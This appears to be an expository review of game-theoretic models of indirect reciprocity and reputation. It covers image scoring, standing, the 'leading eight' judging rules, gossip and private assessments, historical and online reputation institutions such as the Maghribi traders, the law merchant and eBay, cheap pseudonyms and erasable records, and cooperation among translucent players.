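Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, proposed a simple rule. A player's score goes up by one each time they help and down by one each time they refuse. Donors help anyone whose score is high enough. Helping people who are known to have helped others is called indirect reciprocity, because a third party returns the help.

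In the main simulation, 100 players with different cut-offs averaged 2.5 encounters each per generation, and more successful players left more offspring. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, after 166 generations every remaining player helped anyone with a score of zero or more, including newcomers.

Nowak and Sigmund also found a condition that indirect reciprocity must meet. Suppose donors know a recipient's score with probability *q*, and help unless they know it to be bad. Someone who always helps pays *c* as a donor and gets *b* as a recipient. Someone who never helps pays nothing, but gets *b* only from donors who don't know the score, a share 1−*q* of them. Helping therefore pays better if *qb* > *c*, or

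*q* > *c*/*b*.

If the benefit is five times the cost, donors must know the score more than one time in five. A reward that comes a round later must be discounted, and Geng and colleagues derive the condition δ*q* > *c*/*b* for their learning programs. If everyone's score is known, *q* = 1 and the condition becomes δ > *c*/*b*. This is the same as the grim-trigger threshold for a fixed partner, since *g*/(1+*g*) equals *c*/*b* in this game.

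This condition compares helping with never helping, so it doesn't show whether anyone gains by refusing a cheat. Suppose *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and everyone sees everything. Alice is the donor and Bob has a bad score. Refusing him saves her 1, but it also lowers her own score. If that makes the next donor refuse her, she loses 5, so she does better to help Bob.

The same problem arises for any *b* and *c*. Helping costs Alice *c* and improves her score by a fixed amount, whoever the recipient is. If the improvement is worth more than *c*, she should help everybody, including cheats, and if it is worth less, she should help nobody. She is willing to help cooperators and refuse cheats only if it is worth exactly *c*.

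When Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional random changes of strategy, their simulations cycled endlessly. Players who refused to help those with bad scores displaced defectors, unconditional helpers gradually replaced these players, and then defectors returned.

Errors make things worse because the bad labels they cause accumulate. Suppose a label reflects only a person's last action, everyone is a donor once and a recipient once in each round, and one in a hundred attempts to help fails. A donor who refuses someone with a bad label gets a bad label too, so each bad label produces another. Failed attempts add more, and nothing reduces the total. The share of people with good labels falls by 1 per cent a round and halves in 69 rounds. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that indirect reciprocity cannot rest on image scoring once there are errors.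 The programs in Geng and colleagues' image-scoring model avoid the problem only because they have no choice about refusing bad recipients.

One repair keeps the scoring the same but changes whom a donor can help. In Roberts (2015), *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, donors may give to anyone in their group or to nobody, so they can pass over a cheat and help someone else without hurting their own score. Cooperation in this model is almost complete, while random pairing produces the familiar cycles.

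### Excusing justified refusals

The better-known fix changes the rule. Under the economist Robert Sugden's idea of "standing", everyone starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone who is in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing does not lower one's own standing. In 2001 Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein questioned image scoring using a more complicated population structure, and found that standing did better.

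With standing, Alice's incentives depend on whom she meets. Refusing Bob always saves her 1, but she may lose 5 later only if he is in good standing. She now has a reason to help honest people and refuse cheats. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation based on standing is stable even with errors.

The drawback is that observers need higher-order information. To judge Alice's refusal, they must know the standing of the person she refused, which depends on an earlier encounter, which in turn depends on one before that, and so on. Observers can use labels for people's standing instead of tracing the whole chain, provided everyone agrees on the labels.

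Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every judging rule for the donation game in which the verdict on a donor depends on the donor's action, the donor's own label and the recipient's label. Combining the 256 possible rules with 16 ways of acting gave 4,096 systems. Eight of them, known as the "leading eight", sustained a high level of cooperation and resisted every alternative way of acting.

All eight give a good label to anyone who helps a good recipient and a bad label to anyone who refuses one. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Donors with bad labels help good recipients, and so recover their good name. That leaves three situations, each with two possible verdicts, which accounts for the eight rules:

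| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

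Under stern judging, helping a bad recipient is as wrong as refusing to help a good one. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule emerged in a model of competition between groups. Under staying, observers do not judge a donor who meets a bad recipient, so the donor's label does not change. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) study this rule in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*.

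Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, characterise all the rules that are stable when everyone agrees on the labels but actions or judgements can go wrong. The leading eight are a special case of these rules.

### Judging others by the rule you follow

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, ask what the successful rules have in common. In their model, both players act at once, and the verdict depends on both players' labels and actions. This allows 65,536 judging rules, which combine with 16 ways of acting to make 1,048,576 systems. The researchers tested each system in Prisoner's Dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

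A set of 1,024 systems clearly stood out as both cooperative and stable. In all of them, people with good labels cooperate with the good and defect against the bad. When the other player has followed the group's strategy, observers label a person good for following it too and bad for departing from it. Peña and colleagues call such a judging rule "consistent". Of the leading eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent.

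L1 shows what goes wrong otherwise. People who follow it refuse to help those with a bad reputation, but someone with a good reputation who does help them keeps it. An unconditional cooperator can therefore ignore the group's strategy and stay in good standing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this lowers her payoff each time she cooperates with someone she could have refused. In a stag hunt, it raises her payoff, because the person with the bad reputation is cooperating to make amends and mutual cooperation gives both players their highest payoff. Unconditional cooperators can then spread.

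L2 and L6 differ when two people with bad labels meet. Under L6 both should defect, while under L2 both should cooperate, which Peña and colleagues describe as contrition. L6 fails in games of chicken where a lone cooperator gets more than half the payoff from mutual cooperation. In those games, someone in an L6 population does better to cooperate when both labels are bad, even though recovering a good label takes an extra round. Under L2, someone who defects when both labels are bad gets 1+*g* now and −*l* in the next round, compared with 1 in each round for following the rule. Defecting therefore never leaves them better off when *g* < 1 + *l*. When errors of judgement are very rare and no actions fail, L2 is the only one of the eight rules that is stable in all the games.

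Defection, like contrition, can be a consistent way to regain a good reputation. In one family of systems, people with bad labels defect against everybody and observers approve. Peña and colleagues compare these systems to honour cultures, where a person restores his standing by retaliating. The systems are stable in chicken and the stag hunt, but fail in Prisoner's Dilemmas where *g* is above 1.

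The stability test checks only whether anyone gains by acting differently while everyone keeps judging by the same rule. It also assumes that one observer's verdict reaches everyone, so no two people disagree about anybody.

### One mistake, three observers

Suppose Carol, Dan and Eve each keep their own opinions and all follow the same rule from the leading eight. Everyone starts with a good label. Bob then helps someone, but Carol misreads it as a refusal. The table shows whom each observer considers bad after each event.

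| Event | Carol | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob helps, but Carol sees a refusal | Bob | Nobody | Nobody |
| Carol refuses Bob | Bob | Carol | Carol |
| Dan refuses Carol | Bob, Dan | Carol | Carol |
| Eve helps Dan, under stern judging | Bob, Dan, Eve | Carol | Carol |

Carol thinks her refusal was justified, but Dan and Eve see her turn away a man in good standing. When Dan then refuses her, Eve approves and Carol doesn't. Nobody misreads anything or breaks the rule from the second event on.

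If Eve helps Dan, whom Carol considers bad, Carol will judge Eve to be bad too under stern judging, but Eve would keep her good label under simple standing. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) identifies how a rule judges a good person who helps a bad one as the key to how quickly each of the eight rules recovers from a disagreement.

If Carol's mistaken verdict had reached everybody, it would have done much less harm. Dan and Eve would have approved when she refused to help Bob, and he could have regained his good reputation the next time he helped someone.

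In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated all eight rules with private opinions. In a population of 50, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, each bystander saw 90 per cent of encounters and misread 5 per cent of those. Players could follow the rule being tested, always help or never help. They tended to copy whoever was doing well.

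Players followed L2 for 89 per cent of the time, L1 for 30 per cent and L7 for 24 per cent. They followed L3, L4, L5 and L6 for less than 1 per cent each. They followed L8 for 50 per cent of the time, but it produced no cooperation because its followers came to think everyone was bad. Even with L2, average cooperation rarely went above 65 per cent across the conditions that Hilbe and colleagues tried.

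L3 to L6 all give a good label to a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient, so defectors can earn good labels by refusing to help one another. In a population with equal numbers of rule-followers, unconditional helpers and defectors, the rule-followers judged defectors to be good 31 to 50 per cent of the time. This weakness has little to do with disagreement. L1 and L7 are lenient towards people who help bad recipients, so unconditional helpers spread, and then defectors do too. L2 avoids both weaknesses.

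L2 comes first in such different tests, which is encouraging. But L6 is also consistent in Peña and colleagues' sense, and it is among the worst of the eight when opinions are private. Matching judgement to conduct evidently isn't enough when observers disagree.

Stern judging fails because disagreements between observers spread. An observer who reads a donor's action correctly approves of the donor exactly when the observer and donor agree about the recipient. Two observers who both read the action correctly but disagree about the recipient will therefore disagree about the donor too. If each observer misreads 5 per cent of actions, two observers who start in complete agreement agree about only 56 per cent of people after ten rounds of judging, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

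### Getting observers to agree

Gossip can restore agreement between people's opinions. Suppose people use stern judging, see every encounter and misread 5 per cent of them. After each round, some randomly chosen people replace their opinions with those of one common source. The same calculation gives the following long-run results.

| Share who adopt the common view | Two people agree about a third | A rule-follower looks good | A constant defector looks good |
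|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 82% | 79% | 24% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 93% | 11% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 10% |

With no common source, a defector looks as good as anyone else, so nobody has a reason to help. If half the population listens to the source, much of the difference between how defectors and others look returns. The source misreads actions as often as everyone else does, but it still helps because the people who listen to it share the same mistakes.

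Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin (2024) derived the minimum amount of gossip needed to produce enough agreement to stabilise cooperation. They also showed that talking to random peers is mathematically equivalent to consulting a single source once the parameters are adjusted. Biased gossip can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

The last row of the table describes a public institution that judges everyone and announces its verdicts. In 2021 Kessinger and Plotkin, with Arunas Radzvilavicius, modelled such an institution and found that people can do better by adopting its verdicts than by relying on their own. Online ratings are similar, though they pool many people's judgements.

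Software agents can also learn judging rules while they gossip. In Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ten agents play the donation game without being given a rule for judging. They share opinions with their neighbours in a network and combine what they hear with their own experience. Song and colleagues report that shared standards and cooperation emerge together in several kinds of network. However, the training penalises agents for straying from their neighbours' average opinion, so some of the agreement is built in. The agents also have no option to misreport their opinions, which makes their gossip more reliable than most.

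Another approach is to be more forgiving, as with generous tit-for-tat between fixed partners. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) compares occasionally giving a good label to someone who should get a bad one with occasionally helping someone who has a bad label. In its simulations, generous labels mostly added noise and let defectors in. A little generosity in action helped with a few rules, but didn't lead to full cooperation. Generosity works well between two players who remember each other, but with labels, a generous act gives other observers one more thing to disagree about.

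Graded judgement has done better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) model observers who keep a score for each person and help anyone whose score is above a threshold. When Carol misreads Bob's action, she lowers his score a little, but if it stays above the threshold she still helps him, and Dan and Eve see nothing wrong in what she did. Schmid and colleagues find that scores correct such errors, and that four of the leading eight then remain stable when information is private and unreliable.

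Forgiveness and slow judgement also protect people who cheat. In the continuous model in *Local stability of cooperation*, cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio when labels respond weakly to conduct or help responds weakly to labels. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, find a similar trade-off for shared labels. Updating the recipient's label as well as the donor's can speed up recovery from errors, but the rules that recover fastest need a larger benefit from cooperation to be stable.

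Clark and colleagues object to both main approaches, arguing that image scoring gives people too little reason to punish and that standing depends too heavily on the information people have. They therefore prefer records of a player's own actions. These records avoid disagreements about whether a refusal was justified, but they cannot robustly support cooperation in the donation game, where *g* equals *l*.

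### Which information people use

In an early laboratory test in 2000, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski let donors give up some money so that a recipient got a larger amount. Donors could see how the recipient had treated others, and they gave more often to those who had been generous, even though they could hardly expect the same person to repay them.

This shows that people reward generosity towards third parties, but not which rule they use, because someone who had often refused would usually have both bad standing and a low score. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two rules. As Milinski's review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016) explains, each group included one player with secret instructions never to help anyone. Donors who refused to help this player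 should later receive less help under image scoring, but not under standing.

The results fitted image scoring better than standing, because subjects did not fully excuse donors who had refused to help the player who never helped. Memory demands may be part of the reason, since a subject applying standing has to remember both what each donor did and how the recipient had behaved before.

Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels (2005) removed some of this burden by supplying the information directly. They set the cost of helping high or low and varied how much donors knew. Some donors learned nothing about the recipient, some learned the recipient's last action, and some also learned what the recipient's own partner had done before that. Donors with no information sometimes helped, but much less often when helping was expensive. Knowing the recipient's last action increased helping when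 the cost was high. Also knowing the partner's earlier action increased it further at both costs.

So people respond to the context of a refusal when they are shown it, even if they make little use of it when they have to work it out themselves. Image scoring may still be a reasonable shortcut in a short experiment, where its instability over many generations hardly matters. Peña and colleagues' theory suggests a more demanding test, which is to measure how people in the same group act and how they judge others, and see whether the two match.

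## Institutions that keep and pass on records

The models so far mostly assume that a record of Bob's conduct exists and that his next partner can see some of it. In practice, somebody has to produce that record. Bob must keep an identity that the record can be attached to. People who dealt with him must report truthfully what happened, though they may gain nothing by it. The report must reach Alice before she deals with him, and she must have a reason to act on it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews the work of Paul Resnick and colleagues, who defined a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about past behaviour, and who recognised early on that all of these steps are difficult.

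### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could send goods to an agent in Palermo instead of travelling there himself, but the agent might report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Most of the evidence about these traders comes from letters and other papers found in the Cairo Geniza, the storeroom of a Fustat synagogue.

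In 1989 the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi traders kept agents honest through a "coalition". Members hired only other members as agents, and never hired anyone who had cheated one of them. If a known cheat later acted as a merchant, his agents could cheat him without harming their own reputations, much as the standing rule lets people refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing their own good standing.

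*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) explains that a merchant would refuse a capable agent for cheating somebody else because a known cheat has less to lose. Suppose an agent can steal 100 in any season, δ is 0.9, and each season he has a 30 per cent chance of losing his post through no fault of his own. An agent with a good name can find another post at once, so a wage of 10 a season keeps him honest, because 10/(1−0.9) is 100. A known cheat would not find another post, so it takes a wage of 37 to keep him honest. Merchants therefore prefer someone else, provided that switching agents doesn't cost too much. This works only if they expect one another to shun the cheat, because if they expect others to hire him, he has as much to lose as anyone and they have no reason to avoid him.

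One of Greif's cases is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. Word spread that he had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. He eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

False accusations were a danger too. When a merchant accused a Tunisian agent named Yaḥyā of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yaḥyā money withheld it. The head of the North African Jewish community reassured him that people remembered his accuser making such claims before, so accusers evidently risked their reputations as well.

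Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected Greif's account. They pointed out that the traders formed legal partnerships, used Jewish and Muslim courts, and did business with outsiders. Part of the dispute is about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie read one of Abūn's letters as saying that someone had accused him in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any gathering place. In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that a network of trusted associates helped to enforce contracts, but deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership.

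Greif replies that all the sources his critics cite contain at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over agency, while about 15 per cent of the content of the traders' letters concerns other traders' behaviour. He thinks Genoese merchants relied more on courts and on the relationship between the two parties. They had a reason to keep quiet about an agent who cheated them, because a merchant was more likely to collect what a court awarded him if other people still employed the agent.

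The scarcity of lawsuits is weak evidence because, as Greif himself accepts, courts that deter cheating would also hear few cases. The letters are more persuasive evidence of a reputation mechanism, because they show that merchants heard about other people's quarrels and sometimes acted on what they heard. The claim that the merchants formed a closed coalition is harder to defend. Greif now treats the rarity of outside agents as a prediction of his theory, but his 1989 definition of the coalition included the term that members hire only other members.

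Reputation may not need a closed group to work. Drawing on more than 200 letters, Bernstein argues in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019) that local clusters joined by a few long-distance ties could pass on reputations with little or no use of public courts. Information built up within each cluster, and the ties carried enough of it to other clusters that not everyone had to hear everything.

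### A judge who keeps the records

Merchants who do not belong to such a network need some other way to learn about each other. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast proposed one in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), with the medieval Champagne fairs in mind. In their model, traders meet a new partner each round and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. A judge, the "law merchant", keeps records but has no power to seize goods or imprison anyone. Each round goes as follows:

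1. Each trader can pay a fee *Q* to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who was cheated can complain, at a cost *C*, but only if she paid for an inquiry first.
4. The judge establishes the facts and awards her damages *J*.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

Traders deal honestly only if both have inquired and neither has an unpaid judgment. Alice has a reason to inquire because otherwise she could not complain, and Bob would cheat her. If he does cheat her after she has inquired, she has a reason to complain as long as *J* is at least *C*. He has no reason to cheat if *J* is at least *g*. And he prefers to pay the damages if they cost him no more than his future trade is worth:

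*J* ≤ δ(1−*Q*)/(1−δ).

With *g* = 0.5, *Q* = 0.1, *C* = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, any award between 0.5 and 0.9 works. If complaining costs no more than *g*, some award works whenever δ is at least *g*/(1+*g*−*Q*), which is 0.36 here. This is only slightly above the one third that grim trigger needs with a fixed partner, so the judge, for a fee each round, lets strangers cooperate almost as easily as long-term partners.

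In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so the judge answers inquiries but never hears a case. This is another reason to be careful about judging an institution by the number of disputes it hears.

The model still depends on a truthful judge. Milgrom, North and Weingast also consider a judge who could demand bribes, and find that he can stay honest if his future fees are worth enough to him. Edwards and Ogilvie disputed in 2012 that the fairs worked this way, arguing that public authorities enforced contracts there.

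### Ratings on eBay

An online market can store and transmit records at almost no cost. Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser, John Swanson and Kate Lockwood measured what a record was worth in a field experiment, published in 2006 as *The Value of Reputation on eBay*. An established seller with a very good record sold vintage postcards in matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under a new name with little or no history. Buyers were willing to pay more when they saw the established name, and the difference was 8.1 per cent of the selling price.

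Sellers with good records may also write better descriptions or answer questions faster, so comparing different sellers can mislead. Here the same person sold matched goods under both names, so the premium reflects the identity. But it was measured for only one seller in one line of cheap goods, and buyers might pay more for reassurance about an expensive item.

A record is useful only if the ratings in it are honest. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) cites Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis's finding that 99.3 per cent of eBay reviews were positive, although many buyers were dissatisfied. One cause was that buyers and sellers used to rate each other, so a cheated buyer who complained risked a bad rating in retaliation. According to Wolitzky, Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found that the two sides' ratings from 2006 and 2007 were highly correlated. Sellers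 often gave theirs soon after the buyer's, especially when both were negative.

In *Engineering Trust* (2013), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tested two remedies in the laboratory. One hid both ratings until both sides had submitted them, so neither side could rate in response to the other. The other added a rating that only buyers could give. Both made the ratings more informative, and trust and the efficiency of trade improved. eBay went further in 2008 and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Wolitzky thinks the likely reason was concern about retaliation.

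People can also agree to inflate ratings, and repeated dealing makes this easier. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models two researchers who volunteer to review each other's papers and give them undeserved praise. Suppose a reviewer loses *w* by giving this praise and gains *v* by receiving it. If both play grim trigger, permanently ending the exchange after the other's first honest review, the arrangement survives when δ ≥ *w*/*v*. Grim trigger can therefore sustain a corrupt exchange as readily as an honest one, and the corrupt exchange harms those who rely on the reviews.

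### The price of a fresh start

Accurate ratings don't help much if Bob can take a new name whenever his record goes bad. Suppose new names are free and newcomers can expect to earn *D* less over their lifetimes than established players. By cheating an honest partner and starting again, Bob gains *g* now and loses *D* from the next round on, so cheating doesn't pay if

*D* ≥ *g*/δ.

So others must treat newcomers worse than established players, much as players who can walk away from a partner they have cheated face a "hazing period".

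Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by always cooperating while established players sometimes defect against them. Suppose newcomers are rare, one round of cooperation is enough to become established, and established players defect against newcomers with probability *r*. The dues are then *D* = *r*(1+*l*).

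The newcomer must be willing to cooperate even though her partner may be about to defect. By defecting she would gain (1−*r*)*g* + *rl* on average, and she would then have to start again. To deter her, *r* must be at least

*g* / [*g* − *l* + δ(1+*l*)].

With *g* = 0.5, *l* = 1 and δ = 0.9, established players must defect against about 38 per cent of newcomers. A newcomer then loses 0.77 on average. Her partner gains only 0.19, and the other 0.58 is wasted. Patience doesn't remove this loss, since *r*, the share of newcomers defected against, falls only to one third as δ approaches 1.

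Friedman and Resnick proved that if people sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population can do much better than this one. They considered two remedies. One is an entry fee, which lets people trust newcomers but keeps out those who expect to gain little from the market. The other is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace, and use encryption to hide who is behind it.

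The eBay premium looks a lot like these dues. In a smaller experiment, Resnick, Zeckhauser and their co-authors also compared new sellers with one or two negative ratings to new sellers with none, and found no difference in what buyers would pay. This surprised them, but it could be because sellers can get new names for free. If buyers treated a newcomer worse for having a bad rating, she could start again under a new name. Buyers may also have paid little attention to one or two ratings.

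### Deleted and purchased records

Bob could remove only the bad parts of his record instead of dropping all of it. Pei describes sellers who try to get dissatisfied customers to delete reviews by offering a small bribe, such as a gift card, or by threatening to sue for defamation. In a second paper, *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024, published in 2026), players can erase any signal about their own conduct before future partners see it.

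A player who can freely erase signals can always keep her present record, so her expected future payoff never falls. She cooperates only if doing so raises that payoff. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, each act of cooperation must raise it by at least 0.5/δ, and it can never exceed 1.5/(1−δ). If δ is 0.9, she will cooperate at most 27 times, which is less than 3 per cent of a life of a thousand rounds. Pei proves that sufficiently long-lived players almost always defect, however patient they are.

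Very short-lived players have no reason to cooperate either, but some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans if *g* is greater than *l*. In Pei's equilibrium, "juniors" have never cooperated and "seniors" have done so at least once. Seniors defect against everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, to become seniors. This resembles paying dues, except that seniors never cooperate. If players live too long, seniors fill the population, leaving too few juniors to make seniority worth having.

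If *g* is at most *l*, no cooperation survives once players have slight private differences in their payoffs. This reverses the earlier finding for records of a partner's actions, where cooperation needed *g* to be less than *l*. Players with the best records have nothing more to gain, so they always defect. Anyone willing to lose *l* by cooperating with them would also give up *g*, which is no larger, to cooperate with someone else, so players with good records get no special treatment. Which games allow cooperation therefore depends on who controls the record as well as what it contains.

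Erasure also makes records weaker evidence of whether a firm is honest. In Pei's 2023 model, honest firms always supply high quality and never erase anything, while opportunistic firms can choose whether to supply high quality and whether to erase reviews. Since an opportunistic firm can remove its bad reviews, having none proves little, and a firm can show that it is honest only by having a long record.

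Firms with short records suffer when reviews can be erased. Suppose 99 per cent of firms are honest and firms last a thousand rounds on average. If the opportunists all stop at three good reviews and erase every later one, a firm showing exactly three is an opportunist with a probability of about 91 per cent, because few honest firms are that young. Pei proves that if erasing is easy enough and firms live long enough, an opportunistic firm earns close to the minimum in every equilibrium. Reputation still worked in his model of short records, where old actions dropped out automatically and the seller could not choose which to keep.

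A platform might also clear records out of leniency. David Li and Georgy Lukyanov study this in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, using their one-bit record. A young person who cheats a cooperating older partner carries a stigma into the next deal. Some people are honest and cooperate with anyone whose record is clear. The others are strategic and differ in how much they would lose if a partner exploited them.

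When *g* is 0.5 and three quarters of people are honest, there is an equilibrium in which all strategic young people cooperate with partners who have clear records, if the platform clears at most 44 per cent of stigmas. If it clears at least 56 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which none of them do. If it clears every stigma, strategic people always defect. Leniency reduces the expected penalty for cheating. It also makes a clear record weaker evidence of honesty, because more of the people who have one are cheats.

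Good records can also be bought. In 2006, Jennifer Brown and John Morgan described eBay listings that offered nearly worthless items for about a cent, but the real product was a positive rating. These ratings counted as much as those from expensive sales, so a seller could build a record cheaply and then use it to cheat buyers on something valuable.

Selling a whole identity has more mixed effects. If Bob can sell his business name when he retires, he has a reason to protect its reputation until then, which removes the problem of a known last deal. But the buyer may be less careful with it. In a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson, customers can't see when a firm changes hands. Competent newcomers tend to buy average names and improve them, while incompetent ones are more willing to buy very good names and damage them.

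## One-shot games with a partner who predicts you

Bob's record gives him no reason to be honest in his last deal if he has no business name to sell and nobody will hear how the deal went. He may still have a reason to be honest if Alice decides whether to trust him by predicting what he will do, because she is then less likely to trust him if he is going to cheat.

### How good the forecast has to be

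Take a trust game in which Bob gets *R* if Alice trusts him and he honours her trust, *T* if she trusts him and he cheats, and 0 if she doesn't trust him. *T* is larger than *R*. Alice trusts honest people with probability *a* and cheats with probability *b*. An honest Bob earns *aR* on average and a cheating Bob earns *bT*, so honesty pays if

*aR* > *bT*.

With *R* = 1, *T* = 1.5, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4, honesty earns 0.7 and cheating earns 0.6. If Alice gets worse at spotting cheats, *b* rises. Once it reaches 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47, honesty no longer earns more than cheating, even though she is still a good deal more likely to trust an honest person than a cheat.

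Honesty pays when *a*/*b* > *T*/*R*, so only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. Honesty pays even if Alice trusts just 7 per cent of honest people and 4 per cent of cheats, but not if she trusts 90 per cent of honest people and 70 per cent of cheats. If she judges each kind correctly with probability *q*, honesty pays when *q* is above *T*/(*R*+*T*). That threshold is 60 per cent here and 75 per cent in the investor's game, where the trustee keeps either one unit or all three.

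Alice's forecasts also have to be worth using. In the investor's game, she gains 1 by sending the money if the trustee is honest and loses 1 if he isn't, so she should send it if she thinks he is more likely honest than not. Suppose her forecasts are right a little over 75 per cent of the time. If fewer than about a quarter of trustees are honest, even one she forecasts to be honest is more likely to cheat, so she keeps her money. If well over three quarters are honest, she does better to trust everybody, including those she expects to cheat. She then treats Bob the same whatever he is like, so he does better by cheating. Forecasts can therefore keep people honest only where there are enough cheats to make forecasting worthwhile.

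The probabilities also have to describe what would happen to Bob himself if he became more or less honest. Suppose Alice trusts tall people, and tall people happen to be more honest. She will trust honest people more often than cheats, but becoming honest won't make Bob taller, so her forecasts give him no reason to be honest.

### People who are partly readable

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two dispositions that translucent people might have. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever is best for her given what others are doing. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. In a Prisoner's Dilemma among fully transparent people, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another, but nobody would cooperate with a straightforward maximiser.

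Translucent people make mistakes. Let *a* now be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and *b* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. If a share *s* of the population is constrained, and people who don't recognise a cooperator defect, constraint pays when

*a*/*b* > 1 + *g* + *l*(1−*s*)/*s*.

The 1+*g* corresponds to *T*/*R* in the trust game. The last term accounts for the *l* that a constrained maximiser loses when it cooperates with a cheat. With *g* = 0.5, *l* = 1 and a population split evenly between constrained maximisers and cheats, *a* must be two and a half times *b*. The trust game's values of 0.7 and 0.4 would be enough only if more than four fifths of the population were constrained maximisers.

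The economist Robert Frank gave a reason why honest people might be recognisable, which Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) describe in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*. In his account, emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous when they don't benefit from it, and also produce outward signs that are hard to fake, so cooperators can find each other.

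However, a defector who could show the signs of cooperativeness as easily as a cooperator would do very well, so natural selection should favour anyone who learned to fake them. Manson and colleagues cite work suggesting that a continuing arms race between deceivers and sceptics could leave a mixture of frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* adds that such a race can end in a standoff, but that either side might instead get ahead.

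Halpern and Pass (2013) formalized translucency in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. In their example, each of two firms can sue the other. Suing gains a firm a small amount *r*, and being sued loses it a larger amount *p*, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and a decision to sue leaks to the other firm with probability ε. If the other firm would sue in response to a leak but not otherwise, suing is a mistake when *p*ε > *r*. If *p* is 20 times *r*, suing is a mistake whenever the chance of a leak is above 5 per cent. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

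In their general theory, a player asks what the others would do if she changed her strategy, instead of holding their strategies fixed. Suppose everyone is rational in this sense, believes the others would stay rational whatever she did, believes the others believe this too, and so on. Then the theory rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst possible payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can earn as much as 1 and defecting as little as 0, so the theory doesn't rule out cooperation. It doesn't rule out defection either, so it allows cooperation without predicting it.

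In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) derive predictions by adding specific assumptions about players' beliefs. A player who intends to cooperate believes that her partner will cooperate with probability β, and that if she switches to defection, her partner will notice with probability α and defect too. Switching saves her the cost of cooperating but lowers her chance of receiving the benefit from β to β(1−α). She should therefore cooperate if αβ is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. If the benefit is five times the cost and β = 0.6, α must be above a third. If she expects her partner to defect anyway, β is zero and she should defect whatever the value of α.

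Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous laboratory games, where they play over computers and can't reveal their intentions. They suggest that people bring beliefs from daily life that don't hold in the laboratory. Experiments have indeed shown that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. The model also correctly implies that cooperation rises with its benefit and falls with its cost, but almost any theory in which people care somewhat about others would imply the same.

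### A forecast that is already fixed

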